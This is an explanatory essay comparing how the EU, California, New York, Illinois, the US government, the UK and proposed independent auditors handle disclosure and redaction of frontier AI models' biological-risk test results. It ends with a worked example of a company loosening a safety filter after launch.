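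The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. It excludes information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. When experts told the New York Times about alarming chatbot answers, AI companies similarly argued that the information was already public. A developer and a biologist could disagree about whether a clear set of instructions is substantially similar to the same facts scattered across 50 papers.

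Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. They must also keep the full text for five years. If this law had required Anthropic's risk report, the company would have had to explain why it removed the seventh route.

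California does not automatically receive the unredacted text, so the state's Attorney General would need some reason to suspect a redaction before challenging it. Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation, and the penalty is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

The law protects staff who manage the risk of serious safety incidents from retaliation if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. This would cover a biosecurity specialist who believed that the company had cited public safety to hide a bad result. The specialist's report would not become a public record.

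European officials can read what a developer leaves out of its public summary, but the public may not know that anything is missing. In California, the public should at least learn that a passage is missing and why, but no state official has to read the omitted text.

### New York's new office and Illinois's auditors

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, on the New York State Senate's website, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals and replaces the version passed in 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. That version is closer to California's law than the earlier one and gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules.

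Large developers will have to publish a report with a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model or a major update, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, an unofficial summary of the bill. They may redact sensitive details if they explain the redactions and keep full records. The new office could clarify these duties, for example by defining "major update".

Illinois's SB 315 will begin to apply on the same day. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes a similar duty to publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. In the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it does not count as releasing it. California has the same exception. A developer can therefore let SecureBio test a model early without first publishing a report.

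Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all of them. Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must have shown competence in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

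Lawyers disagree about what the audit covers. Morrison Foerster describes it as a check on whether a developer meets the Act's requirements for its safety framework, the document that sets out how the developer manages catastrophic risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a check on compliance with the whole Act. Under the narrower reading, the auditor might not have to check whether the public report on a model's biology tests was accurate.

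Even the wider audit would mainly assess whether the company had complied with the law, although the auditor can recommend improvements. A favourable audit would not show that the model was safe, because a developer could follow its own framework fully and still have set its threshold for biological risk too high.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also get a redacted copy. The developer keeps the full text for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterward. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists grounds for redaction much like California's, covering trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public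 and national security.

| | Who sees the full results | What the public sees | What triggers an update | Who can challenge a redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | AI Office, subject to national security law | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk | A material weakness in the safety argument, and usually every six months for the most capable models | AI Office, which can compare the summary with the full report |
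| California | Developer | Summaries of risk assessments and results, with explained redactions | A new or substantially modified model | Attorney General, in court |
| New York, from 2027 | Developer | Similar summaries, with explained redactions | A new or majorly updated model | The state, under rules that the new office can develop |
| Illinois, with audits from 2028 | Developer, and its auditor as far as the audit requires | Summaries of risk assessments, plus a redacted audit report | A new or substantially modified model, and a yearly audit | The state, though it also gets the redacted audit report |

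### The unpublished US testing framework

The US federal government can access a model before its release only if the company agrees. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before launch. The White House finalised a framework for these reviews by the beginning of August.

By early September the White House had not published its framework for testing AI models or said when it would, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or say whether a company had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process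 "productive".

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper of the center said the public had "a right to know what the government's interpretation of the law is". He saw the secrecy as part of the administration's wider lack of openness about its internal discussions. The White House did not respond to CBS News' requests for comment.

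The government may have good reason to keep some of the framework secret. Its testers may know things about weapons that university biologists do not, and a list of their questions could show an attacker what the testers worry about most. But the government could safely publish which risks it tests for, which agency does the testing, what access it asks for and what happens after a bad result. Harper's objection is strongest for these details.

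Publishing the framework would still leave the results secret. A company could receive a warning about biological risk, release the model anyway and truthfully tell customers that it had completed a government review. To prevent this, the government could name the models it had reviewed and state whether each company had resolved the government's most serious concerns before launch, without publishing any dangerous details.

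### Government testing in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute has published biology results both with and without the names of the models. In May 2024 it reported on the chemistry and biology knowledge of five models identified only by colour. That November, it and its US counterpart published the results of a pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that covered the model's biological abilities.

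Using colours in place of model names lets the institute warn the public about a general trend without showing attackers which model to try. Naming the model makes more sense when the developer has seen the findings before release and had a chance to fix any problems.

The institute also belongs to the network of government evaluators for which the Canadian institute wrote its case for openness. The network completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026. According to UK AISI, the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, bring out a model's abilities and make results comparable, including by paying attention to settings and scoring rules.

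In a separate post for the network, France's institute recommends that evaluators decide before a test what decision it will inform and which results would change that decision. If evaluators also published these plans, readers could see whether a biology score had led to any action.

In late 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Hindustan Times describes as the first of its kind. The lab aims to use AI to speed up medical research and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Neither aim requires it to publish what it learns about particular models.

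A publication policy would be especially useful because up to two-thirds of the lab's money could come from companies whose models it may need to criticise. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind is also expected to give the lab trusted access to its models. To reassure outsiders, the lab could agree on a rule with all three companies before it has any results. Like SecureBio's rule, it would prevent them from removing unfavourable findings.

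### Auditors as an alternative to publication

Private auditors, as well as regulators, could read confidential results on the public's behalf. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that commercial and nonprofit auditors check developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would have secure access to material that the public can't see, and would publish their conclusions.

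Brundage and colleagues start their argument with the limits of publication. Some details should stay secret, and others mean little to a reader without expert knowledge. Public reports also rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or left out a bad result. Governments could check the evaluations, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments should do this alone, because they may lack the expertise, staff and speed.

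An auditor's access could include a model's inner workings, its training records and interviews with staff. The company might show the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

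Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence each audit justifies, on a four-level scale. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more private information and looks at the company as a whole. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4.

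The scale would help readers interpret a favourable result, because a Level 1 auditor could miss a biology test that the company had run and deleted.

With an audit, the public would have to trust the auditor, as it does with STREAM's attestations. An audit could also reduce openness if a company stopped publishing harmless details because an expert had already seen them. Financial auditing is an imperfect precedent, since Enron's auditor approved the company's accounts before it collapsed in 2001.

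The auditor may also depend on the company for money. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and would make staff wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent research into other ways of paying auditors. Financial dependence matters more in AI than in accounting because there are few leading developers. An auditor with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if it offended one of them and lost the contract.

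They also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. This overseer could set standards and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The public would then have to trust the overseer, but it could catch bad audits by repeating some of them.

Checking auditors' work is easier because there are few developers. Suppose auditors complete ten audits in a year and two of them are careless. If the overseer repeats three audits chosen at random, it has a 53% chance of including at least one careless audit, and repeating five raises the chance to 78%. An overseer of ten companies might be able to repeat half of their audits, which would be impractical with thousands.

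Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit if audits became common. Their proposal would still be better than a redacted report that no outsider has read, but it would be a poor substitute for publishing harmless details, such as the model version or the number of test runs.

### A filter loosened after launch

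These rules can lead to different outcomes for the same change. Suppose a large developer launches a model in March 2028 with a filter that blocks 95% of a set of dangerous biology requests. Biologists complain that it also blocks their ordinary work, so in May the company loosens it. The model itself hasn't changed, but 20% of the dangerous requests now get through instead of 5%. SecureBio has measured changes of a similar size in real models.

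**European Union.** The Code lists filters among its examples of safety measures and treats a model with different safeguards as another version of the same model. The argument the company made at launch determines whether it must update its Model Report. If it told the AI Office that the risk was acceptable because the filter blocked at least 90% of dangerous requests, that argument no longer holds. The company would have to repeat the full risk assessment and finish the updated report before loosening the filter. It would then have five business days to give the AI Office the new report, with the change recorded in the log. The public might get a revised summary.

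The company could more easily avoid an update if it had argued that the model knew too little biology to be dangerous, because a weaker filter would not undermine that argument. The Code also lets a company skip its next six-monthly update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed, and the company might claim that a filter is none of these. The Code's definition of a model version counts against that reading, but the Commission could remove the doubt by adding safeguards to the list.

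California requires a new transparency report only if the company has "substantially modified" the model. The law requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides this. If the company's framework counts only changes to the model's weights, loosening the filter would not require a new report. If the framework promised a particular level of protection, the company could face a penalty for breaking that promise. It could change the promise instead, but would have to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

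The company also could not tell customers in June that the filter still blocked 95% of dangerous requests, because the law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The ban does not clearly require the company to correct a March report that was accurate at the time.

New York's new state office could specify in its rules whether a looser filter counts as a major update, perhaps by requiring a report whenever a refusal rate falls by a set amount.

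In Illinois, the company would again need a new report if the modification was substantial. If the company decided the modification was not substantial, an auditor might examine that decision later. If the company receives its audit report each January, the public might not read about the change until February 2029, nine months after it happened. The auditor might mention the change only if it broke the law or the company's framework.

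Under the June order, the US government asks for access to test models before a release, so a change to the filter two months later seems to fall outside the order. The unpublished framework may include later checks, but customers would have no way to know.

Britain's AI Security Institute could retest the public version of the model and report the lower refusal rate, but it would first have to notice the change and then decide whether to name the model.

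Brundage and colleagues offer the most direct answer to this problem. They point out that a change to a model or its software can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, so each finding should state the conditions under which it remains valid. For example, an auditor could write that the biology conclusion holds only while the filter blocks at least 90% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. Software would test the filter every week and mark the conclusion as expired if the rate fell below 90%. Customers would then know they could no longer rely on the audit, and the company would not have to reveal which requests now got through.
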